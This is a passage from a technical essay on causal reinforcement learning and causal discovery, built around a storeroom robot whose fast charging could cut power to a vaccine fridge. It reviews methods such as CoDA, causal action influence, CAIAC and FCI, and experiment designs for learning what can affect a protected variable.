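1. Take two transitions and find the local graph of each.
2. Pick a group of variables that has no links to the rest in either graph.
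3. Copy that group's values from the second transition into the first.
4. Find the local graph of the combined state, and discard the result if the group is no longer separate.

With billiard balls, for example, CoDA can combine one ball's motion from one moment with another ball's motion from a different moment. If the two balls would collide when combined, CoDA rejects the combination in its last step. When n transitions all split into the same m groups, up to nᵐ combinations are possible, so 100 transitions with three groups could give a million.

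In a version of Pong, an agent trained on 25,000 recorded transitions had a success rate of 13%. Adding an equal amount of CoDA data raised it to 44%. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the gain was smaller, from 78% to 85%.

The fourth step is to test for influence in a state that nobody has observed, and the storeroom example shows how this test can fail. Suppose the state lists the charger, the 8 A kettle and the fridge, but not the load. In one record, the robot charges slowly at 4 A with the kettle on. In another, it charges at 12 A with the kettle off. The fridge draws 6 A in both, so each load is 18 A and neither appliance affects the fridge. Combining the 12 A charging from one record with the kettle use from the other gives a load of 12 + 8 + 6 = 26 A. The true local graph for that state links both appliances to the fridge's power, so CoDA would discard the combination if it used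 that graph. A local graph learned from these records would probably not contain the links, and CoDA would then add a false record of the fridge running normally at 26 A.

Pitis and colleagues warn that a learned model of the local graph may not carry over to the new combinations, which could create invalid data and harm the agent. In their tests with bouncing objects, CoDA always did best with the true local graph. For tasks where a robot pushes or slides objects, they used a handwritten rule that treated objects as independent when they were more than 10 cm apart.

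### Causal action influence

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, ask a narrower question: can the agent's next action affect one chosen variable from the current state? Let s be the current state, A the action, and Y′ the variable's next value. Their measure, *causal action influence*, is the conditional mutual information between action and next value:

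C(s) = I(Y′; A | S = s) = average over actions a of KL( p(Y′ | s, a) ‖ p(Y′ | s) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The second distribution, p(Y′ | s), mixes the outcomes of all the actions, so the score is zero when every action leads to the same distribution of next values.

Wang and colleagues' Causal Dynamics Learning also uses conditional mutual information, but averages it over all recorded states, so a link that appears in few of them can fall below the threshold. Scoring each state separately avoids this problem.

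The score depends on the state, not on the action the agent takes, so it measures what the agent *can* affect, as the path test does. If a robot arm is next to an object and moves away, the score for that state is still high, because another action would have touched the object.

To compute the average, we need a probability for each action. Seitzer and colleagues prove that a single policy is enough to decide whether there is any influence, as long as it gives every action some chance. If two actions lead to different distributions of Y′, the outcome will depend on the action under any policy that sometimes takes each of them. So if there is no dependence under a policy that tries every action, all actions lead to the same distribution, and no other policy could reveal a difference. Seitzer and colleagues therefore draw actions uniformly at random. The storeroom's log does not meet the condition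 that every action has some chance, because the robot never tried the fast setting.

The size of the score does depend on the policy. If one of two equally likely actions trips the breaker, the influence on the fridge's power is 1 bit. If only one of a hundred does, the score falls to about 0.08 bits, though that action is just as harmful. Its own term in the average is 6.6 bits, so for a protected variable the largest term seems a better alarm than the average. (Seitzer and colleagues do use the largest term, but to choose which action a robot should explore.)

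They estimate the score in six steps:

1. Train a neural network on recorded transitions to predict Y′ from the state and the action. Its output is the mean and variance of a normal distribution.
2. For the state in question, draw K actions at random. The detection tests used K = 64.
3. Run the network once for each action, which gives K normal distributions.
4. Average these distributions to approximate p(Y′ | s).
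5. Compute the divergence of each distribution from the average, using an approximate formula, and take the mean of the K results.
6. Classify the state as one of influence if the mean is above a threshold.

Several of these steps can miss a real effect. If the harmful actions make up a thousandth of all actions, 64 random draws will miss them 94% of the time. Assuming a normal distribution can also hide a difference in shape. Suppose one action gives the fridge a normally distributed temperature with mean 5 °C and standard deviation 5 °C, while another makes it 0 °C or 10 °C with equal probability. The means and variances match, so the estimated influence is zero. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025), which applies the score to virtual reality, still assumes normal distributions.

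### How well the detector worked

Seitzer and colleagues tested the detector in simulation, mainly on a robot arm that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The table gives AUC and F1. AUC is the probability that a state with influence scores higher than a state without it, so 0.5 is chance. F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1.

| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.97 | 0.89 |
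| Uncertainty of the object's next position | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Contact between arm and object, from the simulator | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a transformer (the method from CoDA) | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The arm could influence the object in 45.3% of the test states, so a detector that always predicted influence would have an F1 of 0.62. The attention weights did no better. In a simpler simulation, where an agent on a line pushes an object by running into it, causal action influence had an AUC of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.95.

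The F1 figures are for the best possible threshold, which can be found only if the correct answers are already known. An F1 of 0.89 is compatible with a recall as low as 0.80, which means missing a fifth of the states with influence. The "correct" answers for the robot arm came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step.

Detection was worse on a second dataset from a robot acting at random, in which only 3.3% of states had influence. Seitzer and colleagues show an episode in which the arm briefly touches the object and then hovers near it. The rule of thumb classes the hovering states as influence, but the detector does not detect influence in them. Failing to detect influence is the more serious kind of error for a protected variable, because it has the same consequence as a missed edge.

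The measure's original purpose was to steer robots towards influence. With the score as its only reward, a robot learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Anyone using the measure to protect a variable would need to reverse the score's sign, so that the robot is penalised for influence instead of rewarded.

### One step or several

In the storeroom, the action is either to charge or not to charge, each with probability one half. The state includes whether the charger is set to slow or fast. The breaker responds within the same step, and the fridge temperature responds to the power one step later.

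With the slow charger, the power stays on whichever action the robot takes, so the influence on W is 0 bits. With the fast charger, charging cuts the power and not charging leaves it on. The mixture is then half "on" and half "off". Each action's outcome is certain, so its divergence from the mixture is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The influence on W is the average of these divergences, which is also 1 bit.

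| Charger | Influence on power after one step | Influence on temperature after one step | Influence on temperature after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fast | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A one-step measure of influence on the fridge temperature is zero in every state the storeroom can be in, although one action destroys the vaccines. Tripping the breaker doesn't change the temperature within one step, and once the breaker has tripped, the fridge warms up whatever the robot does next.

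We could apply the measure to every variable on the path, and it would flag W, but we would need to know the path first. Seitzer and colleagues measure only what the agent's action affects directly. They leave influence between objects to future work, and describe it as a prerequisite for detecting multi-step effects. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) extends the measure to the effect of one agent's action on another agent's next state, but that is still a single step.

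Another option is to compare action and outcome over a longer horizon, as in the table's last column. The model must then predict several steps ahead, and its errors can accumulate. We also have to specify what the agent does in the meantime, since a later action may undo or complete the effect.

Slow effects are another reason to look ahead. Suppose an action warms the fridge by 0.1 °C per step, and its temperature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The one-step influence is about 0.007 bits, which a threshold would probably discard. But if the warming builds up, fifty steps bring the vaccines to 10 °C.

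The result also depends on the list of possible actions. If the robot could choose between no charging, slow charging and fast charging at every step, its influence on the power would be 0.92 bits even on an ordinary day. This figure correctly describes what the robot can do, but it no longer separates ordinary states from dangerous ones. Bits measure how well the action determines the outcome, so bounding the size of an effect, such as how many degrees the fridge warms, needs a separate calculation.

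### The model behind the score

These scores for the storeroom come from its true mechanisms. A robot would have to use a model trained on its log, which makes the measure least reliable in novel states, where we most need it. The power is always on in the log, so the model would most likely predict that it stays on under fast charging too, and the influence would be 0 bits instead of 1.

An influence score for a particular state can be wrong even when the causal graph is correct, because the score also depends on the learned functions. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) reports that models trained on noisy data could make errors on unfamiliar data even when they had the true direct causes of every variable. A certificate from the full graph avoids this problem because it requires only that the arrows be correct.

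Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relies on a correct model and that neural networks sometimes struggled to learn how actions affect objects. They also note that the actions used for scoring must overlap with those in the data.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, apply the model only to recorded states. Their method, CAIAC, recombines recorded transitions much as CoDA does. It uses causal action influence to find the objects that the robot could not affect in each recorded state, and it swaps only those. It omits CoDA's final check on the combined state because that check would apply a learned measure outside its training distribution, where Armengol Urpí and colleagues expect it to be error-prone. They accept that a small fraction of the new transitions may be physically impossible as a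 result.

CAIAC's choice to skip this check is sensible for training data, where a few bad examples among many do limited harm. Someone judging a single novel state cannot skip it, because the check is the judgement they have to make.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested CAIAC in a simulated kitchen. The recordings showed the robot doing its tasks in only a few fixed orders, so they included few combinations of open and closed doors. The test began from unfamiliar combinations.

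| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | No added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the kettle | 81% | 18% | 7% |
| Open the microwave | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Open the sliding cabinet | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Turn on the burner | 13% | 1% | 1% |

On two other tasks, a light switch and a hinged cabinet, no method succeeded more than 1% of the time. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suspect that the recordings do not show how to do some of the tasks from the robot's starting position.

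These results are good evidence that the added data help a robot cope with new combinations of familiar objects, but not that the influence score is accurate in new states, since CAIAC computes it only for recorded ones. The method also assumes that objects rarely affect each other. That is reasonable for kettles and cabinets, but in the storeroom the harm passes from one appliance to another through the circuit, and the assumption would remove that link.

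### Newer methods and unfamiliar states

More recent methods estimate the whole local graph instead of one action's influence. SPARTAN, by Lei and colleagues, is a transformer that switches links between objects on or off in each state. Training removes as many links as possible while keeping the prediction error at the level of a fully connected model. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, its local graphs differed from the true ones by 1.17 arrows on average, compared with 6.29 for graphs read off an ordinary transformer's attention weights and 8.77 for a single graph fitted to all states.

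Lei and colleagues ran two kinds of test on changed scenes. The first, like the example of the lamp over the hall thermometer, checked for links that should be absent. They removed objects that did not influence the object whose motion the model was predicting. In the physics simulation, this changed the ordinary transformer's error by 138% and the single-graph model's by 74%. SPARTAN was the most robust of the three.

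The second test used environments with new combinations of changes, or a new number of objects. SPARTAN adapted best, but each model first received five recorded sequences from the new environment. To collect five sequences of fast charging, the robot would have to spoil the vaccines. Without those sequences, training on the log would remove the link from the load to the power, because the link never improves a prediction in the log. Lei and colleagues do not prove that their method finds the true local graph, and they caution that it may be unable to adapt to completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

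*Causal Process Models* (2025) also builds a separate graph for each time step from what is currently in view. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) keeps some uncertainty by sampling graphs from a learned distribution, so a doubtful arrow appears in some of them. But the distribution reflects how much each variable contributed to predictions in training, and it stays fixed after training. In the storeroom's log, the load contributes nothing to predicting the power, so few of the sampled graphs, if any, would contain an arrow from load to power.

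*CausalGDP* (2026) comes closer to addressing what a new action would do because, before the agent acts, it uses a causal graph to find which parts of the action influence future states. It suggests estimating the graph with standard discovery algorithms, so the results would omit any link those algorithms miss.

Many newer models predict a compressed code for the next state instead of the state itself, which can hide influence in another way. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that such a model can give two physically different outcomes the same code and still predict that code perfectly. Compression cannot add information, so

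I(code of Y′; A | s) ≤ I(Y′; A | s),

and merging outcomes can only lower the score. If a camera-based model gave a running fridge and a dead one the same code, the fast charger would have 0 bits of influence on the code, even if the log were full of overloads. The paper's remedy is to train the model to work out which action was taken from the codes before and after it, which penalises merging outcomes that different actions produced.

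*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that models of this type can recover the separate causal components of a state if actions cause enough variation in how the state changes. It also reports that the learned dynamics transferred better to robot settings held out of training. The storeroom's log does not meet the proof's condition, because the power stayed on at every charging current the robot has tried.

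## Why the causal graph is hard to learn

A certificate of non-influence requires a causal graph. In the storeroom, a wiring diagram can supply the graph, but most systems don't come with one. Researchers therefore try to infer the arrows from records of the system running undisturbed, a task known as *causal discovery*. The records may not show which way a link runs, which mostly leads to needless alarms. They may also show no trace of a real link, in which case a certificate can be false.

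### Different graphs that fit the same data

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes two models of three on/off variables. In the first, X is a fair coin toss, Z copies X but flips it with probability a, and Y copies Z but flips it with probability b. The second reverses the direction of copying, so Y is the fair coin toss, Z copies Y but flips it with probability b, and X copies Z but flips it with probability a.

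Each combination of values is as probable in one model as in the other, so no amount of recorded data can distinguish them. For example, all three variables are off with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)/2 in both. But if someone switches X on by hand, Y is on with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) in the first model and ½ in the second, where X is at the end of the chain. With a = b = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.82 and 0.5.

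The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y each imply only one independence, that of X and Y given Z. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) gives Verma and Pearl's test for this. Two graphs without loops are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes aren't linked to each other. The graph X → Z ← Y has such a collider, so data can distinguish it from the other three.

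Suppose the storeroom's log included many overloads, and the compressor's draw varied a little, so that C and L were no longer redundant. Given unlimited data and faithfulness, a discovery algorithm would find the five true links and the collider W → T ← R, which fixes the direction of two of them. The other three, C – L, L – W and R – M, could still point either way, as long as they created no new collider. That allows three arrangements of C, L and W and two of R and M, or six graphs in all. The charger can affect the fridge in only two of the six, and the hall thermometer can affect it in three.

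The search for paths can keep this ambiguity from producing a false certificate by treating every undirected link as if it might point forward. It will then cover every path in the true graph, provided that the links themselves are right. In the storeroom, the search would correctly list the fridge as something the charger can affect. It would also list the fridge as something the thermometer can affect, which is a false alarm.

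Background knowledge, such as the fact that thermometers do not heat rooms, can remove some of the ambiguity. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can also help. Ghassami and colleagues note that the data identify a unique graph if all relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, or if the relations are non-linear in certain ways. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, mentions a method that predicts one variable from another and tests whether the errors are independent of the predictor. It treats the direction in which they are independent as the causal one. Ghassami and colleagues warn that such assumptions usually require the noise to be additive, which may be unrealistic. For example, a breaker that is either on or off does not fit this form.

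### Hidden common causes

So far, we have assumed that the records include every variable that influences two others. Medical records, however, often leave out a patient's socioeconomic status, which can affect both the treatment and the outcome, as Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Such a *hidden common cause* makes the data much less informative. For any model whose variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues construct another model that produces exactly the same records, but in which one hidden variable affects every recorded variable and no recorded variable affects any other.

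A hidden cause can also conceal a real effect. It did so by cancellation in Soares and colleagues' model, but it can also do so by determining who gets a treatment. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of patients have a hidden trait A, and half, independently, have a hidden trait B. Patients take a treatment if they have both traits or neither. Those with A recover with or without treatment, and those with only B recover if treated. But patients with only B never take the treatment, so nobody in the records benefits from it. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones, but three quarters would recover if a doctor treated everyone.

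Some algorithms allow for hidden common causes and can still show that one variable does not affect another. The best known is FCI (Fast Causal Inference). Suppose the storeroom's log leaves out the room temperature R but records when staff switch on a small lamp H over the hall thermometer. Suppose it also covers some power cuts that started in the street. FCI could then reason as follows:

1. H is correlated with the thermometer reading M, and M with the fridge temperature T, but H is not correlated with T.
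2. If M affected T, the lamp would affect T through M, and H and T would be correlated. So M does not affect T.
3. The power W is correlated with T but not with M. If T affected M, power cuts would change the thermometer reading. So T does not affect M.
4. M and T are correlated although neither affects the other, so they share a hidden cause.

FCI marks such a pair as M ↔ T. Malinsky (2024) explains in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* that this mark excludes a directed path between the two variables. Here, passive data alone is therefore enough to show that neither variable affects the other.

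The certificate depends on faithfulness, because step 2 infers no effect from a missing correlation. If the thermometer switched on a heater beside the fridge at 50 °C, and the lamp never took the reading above 40 °C, the log would look exactly the same.

Learning a graph with feedback loops requires further assumptions. *A constraint-based algorithm for causal discovery with cycles, latent variables and selection bias* handles loops together with hidden variables and records that include only selected cases. It assumes linear relations with independent errors, so it again can't be applied to the breaker.

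### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues, following Pearl, arrange causal questions in three layers. The lowest concerns what we would see, the next what would happen if we intervened, and the highest what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above unanswered. For the step from seeing to intervening, this is true of every model, because there is always another model that produces the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention.

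*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about the records, but answering every question about interventions takes an amount of information that grows as n². Unlimited records do not reduce that amount. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a small deterministic version of the problem, in which models fit the same recorded history but give different results under intervention. The storeroom with a 20 A breaker and the one with a 32 A breaker are an example.

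Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. With added assumptions, such as faithfulness, one can often recover parts of the graph from records, but the records can't confirm those assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) concludes that assumptions strong enough to justify causal inference are statistically unverifiable even in principle. Its formal result concerns the step from experiments to questions about past cases, and it holds even when the order of the variables in time is known. Support for such assumptions has to come from outside the records, such as from a wiring diagram or an experiment.

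### How a real link disappears

Constraint-based algorithms, one of the oldest and most widely used families of methods for learning causal graphs, begin with a link between every pair of variables and remove links from there. PC, the standard example, removes a link when a statistical test finds the two variables independent given some set of others. *A Bayesian Approach to Constraint Based Causal Inference* (2012) explains that one such finding, for any set, is enough to remove the link.

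A real link therefore has to survive every test. If each test detects it 80% of the time and the algorithm runs four independent tests, the link survives with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. This is only a rough guide, because tests on the same data are not independent. The survey of independence tests lists correct test decisions among these algorithms' assumptions, along with faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes.

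Ordinary independence tests are poorly suited to deciding which links to remove from the graph. They start from the hypothesis that two variables are independent and reject it only if the data would be surprising were it true. When a test fails to reject the hypothesis, the algorithm removes the link, even though the variables may be dependent and the data too few to show it.

The weak link from the room to the fridge illustrates the problem. Suppose the room temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and everything else that affects the fridge adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Since only a tenth of a change in the room reaches the fridge, the correlation between the two temperatures is about 0.2. The table shows how often a standard correlation test would miss this link with one reading a day. The *significance level* is the probability that the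 test reports a dependence between independent variables.

| Significance level | False links per 100 independent pairs | Link missed, 50 days | Link missed, 200 days | Link missed, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 89% | 42% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 72% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 46% | 7% | 0.1% |

A stricter significance level removes more real links from the graph, although scientists usually regard it as more careful. A looser level is safer for certifying that a state cannot affect protected variables, because a false link causes only a needless alarm.

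Cancelling effects make links even weaker. If a better thermostat let through a hundredth of a change in the room instead of a tenth, the correlation would drop to about 0.02. Detecting it with 80% probability at the 0.05 level would take about 19,600 daily readings, or more than 50 years. The usual defence of faithfulness is a probability-zero argument. Ibeling and Icard note that critics object to such arguments because they depend on a particular way of assigning probabilities to models. That objection seems strong for thermostats, which are designed to cancel effects.

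Malinsky argues that analysts who will use a graph to estimate an effect should limit the chance of removing real links and prefer graphs with more links.

His remedy is to reverse the test. It starts from the hypothesis that the association is larger than a chosen margin, and it removes the link only if the data reject this. Too little data then leaves links in place. With a margin of 0.1 for the correlation and a 0.05 level, even an observed correlation of exactly zero would justify removing a link only after 272 days of readings. The drawback is a denser graph, in which more actions have a path to a protected variable. A removed link may also still have an effect smaller than the margin.

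### Three thousand safe charges

More data does not help with a threshold that the data never cross. Suppose the storeroom's log contains 3,000 slow charges, and the breaker has never tripped. If each charge trips it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no trips is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998.

At 95% confidence, then, a slow charge trips the breaker less than about 0.1% of the time. (A handy approximation for n charges without a trip is 3/n.)

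The bound applies only to slow charging. The log contains no fast charges, so the same calculation with n = 0 gives an upper bound of 100% on the trip rate for fast charging, which is also the true rate. Three million slow charges would lower the bound for slow charging to about one in a million but would provide no more information about fast charging. They also would not change the odds between a 20 A and a 32 A breaker, because slow charging never trips either one.

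Malinsky's reversed test doesn't solve this problem either. Applied to the charger current and the fridge temperature, it would indicate that the two are almost unrelated, which is correct for slow charging. The power supply W has the same value in all 3,000 entries, so no test could show that it depends on the load. An analyst should mark every link to or from such a variable as untested rather than absent.

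### Tests on systems with known graphs

To find out how many real links an algorithm misses, researchers need a system whose graph they already know. *CausalDynamics* (2025) reports that for systems that evolve over time, real examples are few and lack a fully resolved causal graph. It offers simulated data from more than 5,300 graphs instead.

One real exception is the Causal Chambers, devices built so that their physics determines the graph. *FoundCause* (2026) describes the light tunnel, which has a controllable light source, rotating polarisers and light sensors. Its dataset has 20 variables, 10,000 samples and 39 true arrows. Since 20 variables allow 380 possible arrows, a graph with no arrows would get 341 of them right, or 90%. Accuracy is therefore an even worse measure here than in Wang and colleagues' manipulation environment, where such a graph would score about 76%.

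*CDFM* (2026) introduces a discovery model trained entirely on simulated mechanisms and tests it on Causal Chamber data. The model scored 0.833 on one performance measure, where the best competitor scored 0.763, and 0.522 on a second, where the best competitor, PC, scored 0.446. The reported spreads on the second measure, 0.187 and 0.167, are more than twice the difference between the two scores, so the result is weak evidence that the new model is better. It does suggest that training on simulations can carry over to a physical system.

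These scores don't settle whether either method is good enough for a certificate, because they don't show which true arrows each method missed.

*CasualSynth* (2026) examines where the errors occur, using a modelled system instead of a real one. It ran PC on 1,000 samples from ALARM, a standard network that represents the monitoring of hospital patients. Errors clustered among the ventilation equipment variables, some of which almost determine the next, and around outcomes with many direct causes. PC was limited to holding four variables fixed in any one test, and some outcomes had more causes than that. Both features are common in safety problems, since a circuit is a chain of nearly determined variables and a protected variable is often an outcome with many causes.

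### When the variables must be learned too

A robot with a camera records pixels rather than variables such as load and temperature. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to learn such variables, and often the graph as well, from images, text or other raw data.

Without extra assumptions, this problem has no unique solution, even for two unrelated variables. Suppose each image depends on the room temperature and the circuit load. Let r and l be the two quantities, scaled so that both have a standard normal distribution, and suppose they are independent. Now define

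u = (r + l) / √2 and v = (r − l) / √2.

Like r and l, u and v are independent and normally distributed, and they determine the image just as completely. A learner that sees only the images has no reason to prefer r and l. But a change in the load alters both u and v, so a graph with these variables needs an arrow from the charger to each of them. The true graph has no arrow from the charger to the room temperature, and a graph with u and v cannot represent that.

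Theorems in this field add assumptions that rule out such mixtures. They generally require that the raw data determine the hidden variables, and many also require data from interventions on each hidden variable separately. Under these assumptions, a learner can recover the variables up to their order and scale. For example, it might isolate the load without knowing that it is a load or that people measure it in amperes.

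A learner trained on images of slow charging might have no variable for the power, because the power never changed. An analyst who later consulted the wiring diagram could not simply add the missing arrow, since the model would have no variable for it to point to.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a related limit for hospital records, which reflect both the patient's physiology and how each hospital provides care, including which tests its staff order. It shows that the records do not determine how the underlying physiology relates to the outcome at each hospital. Under the paper's causal graph, this relation equals the effect of intervening on the physiology, so the records do not determine that effect either.

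## Learning what affects a protected variable without disturbing it

Experiments can answer questions that records leave open. To find out whether fast charging affects the vaccines, someone could charge fast and watch the fridge, but if it does, the test would spoil them. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* points out that causal discovery usually assumes it is possible to intervene on every variable, which is often not the case in real applications. Protecting a variable rules out two kinds of experiment: setting the variable itself, and varying its causes enough to push it outside its limits.

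### What each restriction costs

A ban on setting the protected variable loses little useful information. An intervention changes only variables downstream of its target, as *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) also states. Heating the fridge to 20 °C would therefore show what the fridge temperature affects, which is nothing in the storeroom, but safety depends on what affects the fridge temperature.

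Setting T could still help show which way a known link runs, but so can setting the variable at the other end. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018) considers experiments planned in advance, when the records have already shown which variables are linked and there are no hidden common causes. Such a plan is guaranteed to find a link's direction only if some experiment sets exactly one of the two linked variables. Every link to T has another variable that can be set instead, so a plan that never sets T can still guarantee finding every direction. Ghassami and colleagues cite a similar result, that N − 1 single-variable experiments are enough for N variables when N is more than two. The variable left out can be the protected one.

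But this ban doesn't protect the fridge. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) examines decisions where some variables cannot be set. These variables continue to respond to their causes, including interventions on other variables, so changing the charger current can still affect T.

Protecting the vaccines requires restricting experiments on the causes of T, which limits learning much more. If experiments on both W and T are barred, no set of experiments planned in advance is guaranteed to reveal the direction of the link between them. *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2021) reports the same asymmetry in a simulated tree of five variables. Its method found the graph faster than with no restriction when experiments were barred on the three variables that affect nothing, but it did not find the correct graph when they were barred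 on the two variables that affect others. The test used a single small graph, but the result is what the theory predicts.

### A small graph by hand

Suppose again that the storeroom's log included many overloads and that the compressor's draw varied a little. The records would leave open only the directions of C – L, L – W and R – M, with three possible arrangements of C, L and W. The table shows which of the first two directions each experiment would settle, if every real effect showed up.

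| True arrangement | Vary the charger current C | Vary the load L |
|---|---|---|
| C → L → W | both links | both links |
| C ← L → W | C – L only | both links |
| C ← L ← W | C – L only | both links |

Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2018), in *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, score an experiment by the number of edge directions it settles, averaged over all graphs that fit the records. Varying L scores higher than varying C (2 against 4/3), but the power responds to the load only above 20 A, where the fridge loses its supply.

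Adding a smaller load in the same experiment could give a misleading result. If someone plugs in a 2 A lamp, the load rises from 10 A to 12 A and the power stays on. Under the usual rule, we would conclude that L does not affect W, so the arrow must run from W to L and the charger has no path to the fridge. In this case we could catch the mistake by checking the log, because C → L ← W is a collider that the records rule out.

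Raising the charger's current, C, from 3 A to 5 A raises the load, L, from 9 A to 11 A, so C affects L. Only one of the three arrangements contains the arrow C → L, and it also contains L → W. The experimenter has therefore learned, without causing an overload, that the load affects the power.

This inference is one of four known as *Meek's rules*. *From Observation to Orientation* (Elrefaey and Pan, 2025) uses them to infer the direction of further links from experimental results. If X → Y is known, Y – Z is undirected, and X and Z are not linked, then the arrow must be Y → Z, because Z → Y would create a collider. Warming the room by 1 °C raises the hall thermometer's reading, which establishes the remaining link as R → M and leaves one of the six possible graphs after two mild experiments. The fridge warms by only 0.1 °C when the room is warmed.

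The rule applies only if X and Z are not directly linked. If C and W were also directly linked, varying C would settle the directions of two of the three links and leave L – W undetermined. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) shows more generally that when n variables are all linked to one another, setting k of them at the same time settles the directions of k(n − k) links.

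Meek's rules also cannot add a link that does not appear in the records. The storeroom's actual log contains no overloads, so it shows no link between L and W for the rules to orient.

### Budgets and prohibitive costs

Choosing experiments by hand becomes impractical for large graphs. Lindgren and colleagues assign each variable an intervention cost and look for the plan with the lowest total cost that is guaranteed to reveal the direction of every edge. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They prove that a modified greedy algorithm finds a plan whose total cost is at most slightly more than twice the minimum.

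In this framework, a protected variable can have an infinite cost, so the algorithm never sets it. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) also assigns infinite costs to variables that cannot be set. But if two linked variables both have infinite cost, so does every plan that guarantees learning the direction of every link, which is the problem with banning experiments on both W and T.

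A cost can also apply to a combination. Elrefaey and Pan suggest giving an infeasible combination an extra cost larger than the whole budget. In the storeroom, the planner could then use the 8 A kettle or 12 A charging in an experiment, but not both together, because that would overload the circuit. Someone must already know about the danger to enter this cost.

If the budget is too small to settle every direction, the aim is to settle as many as possible. Ghassami and colleagues add one variable at a time, always choosing the one that increases the average score most. They prove that this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible average if the score is computed exactly, and it did much better in their simulations.

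| Graphs tested | Variables | Single-variable experiments | Share of undirected links oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 2 | 90% (best possible 91.6%) |
| Random | 20 | 3 | over 90% |
| Gene networks from *E. coli* and yeast | 100 | 5 | at least 65% |

Elrefaey and Pan choose each experiment after seeing the results of earlier ones. They compared this method with random choice on nine benchmark networks of 8 to 724 variables. In a network of 109 variables, random choice took over 40 more rounds in the median case, because progress depended on setting one variable that has 106 links. In the largest network, the two methods performed about equally, because the directions of many links were already known from the records alone.

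These results suggest that learning a graph may take few experiments, but they are probably too optimistic for a protected variable. Both groups let their algorithms set any variable. Forbidding experiments that set the variable with 106 links could remove most of the advantage that Elrefaey and Pan found. Their simulations and the gene network tests also started from the correct links, so the algorithms only had to learn the directions.

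The share of links oriented is also the wrong target here, since a plan could orient 90% of them and miss the one that leads to the vaccines. Elrefaey and Pan describe an alternative that counts only the links relevant to a chosen question, such as which variables directly cause a given one. That would suit a protected variable better, though their reported simulations use the general objective.

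Feedback loops and hidden common causes make it harder to learn what affects a protected variable. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, allow both and prove that the combination can require more and larger experiments than loops alone. With no limit on experiment size, their method recovers every arrow, but a single experiment may set up to n − 1 of the n variables. An experiment that sets n − 1 variables must set either the protected variable or everything that could affect it.

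### Time order and natural variation

Timing can rule out some causal directions without an experiment. An effect cannot precede its cause, so if the log shows the power failing before the fridge warms, the warming did not cause the failure. The readings must be frequent enough to show which came first, and the clocks must agree.

Time order can rule out a causal arrow but cannot establish one. On a warm afternoon, the hall thermometer reading (M) rises within minutes, while the fridge temperature (T) rises much more slowly. M changes before T even though it has no effect on T.

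Natural variation can stand in for some experiments. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) treats changes between datasets or over time as natural soft interventions, which change a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes. A hot summer shows how room temperature affects the fridge, and a power cut in the street shows how quickly the fridge warms without power. Neither shows that the charger can cut the power, because that takes an overload. Records from another storeroom with an overloaded circuit could show it, if the two circuits work alike.

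The natural change must also have no other route to the outcome. A heat wave might both cut the street's power and warm the room. An analyst who compared fridge temperatures on days with and without power cuts would then blame the power cuts for warming partly caused by the hot room.

### Small changes to the causes

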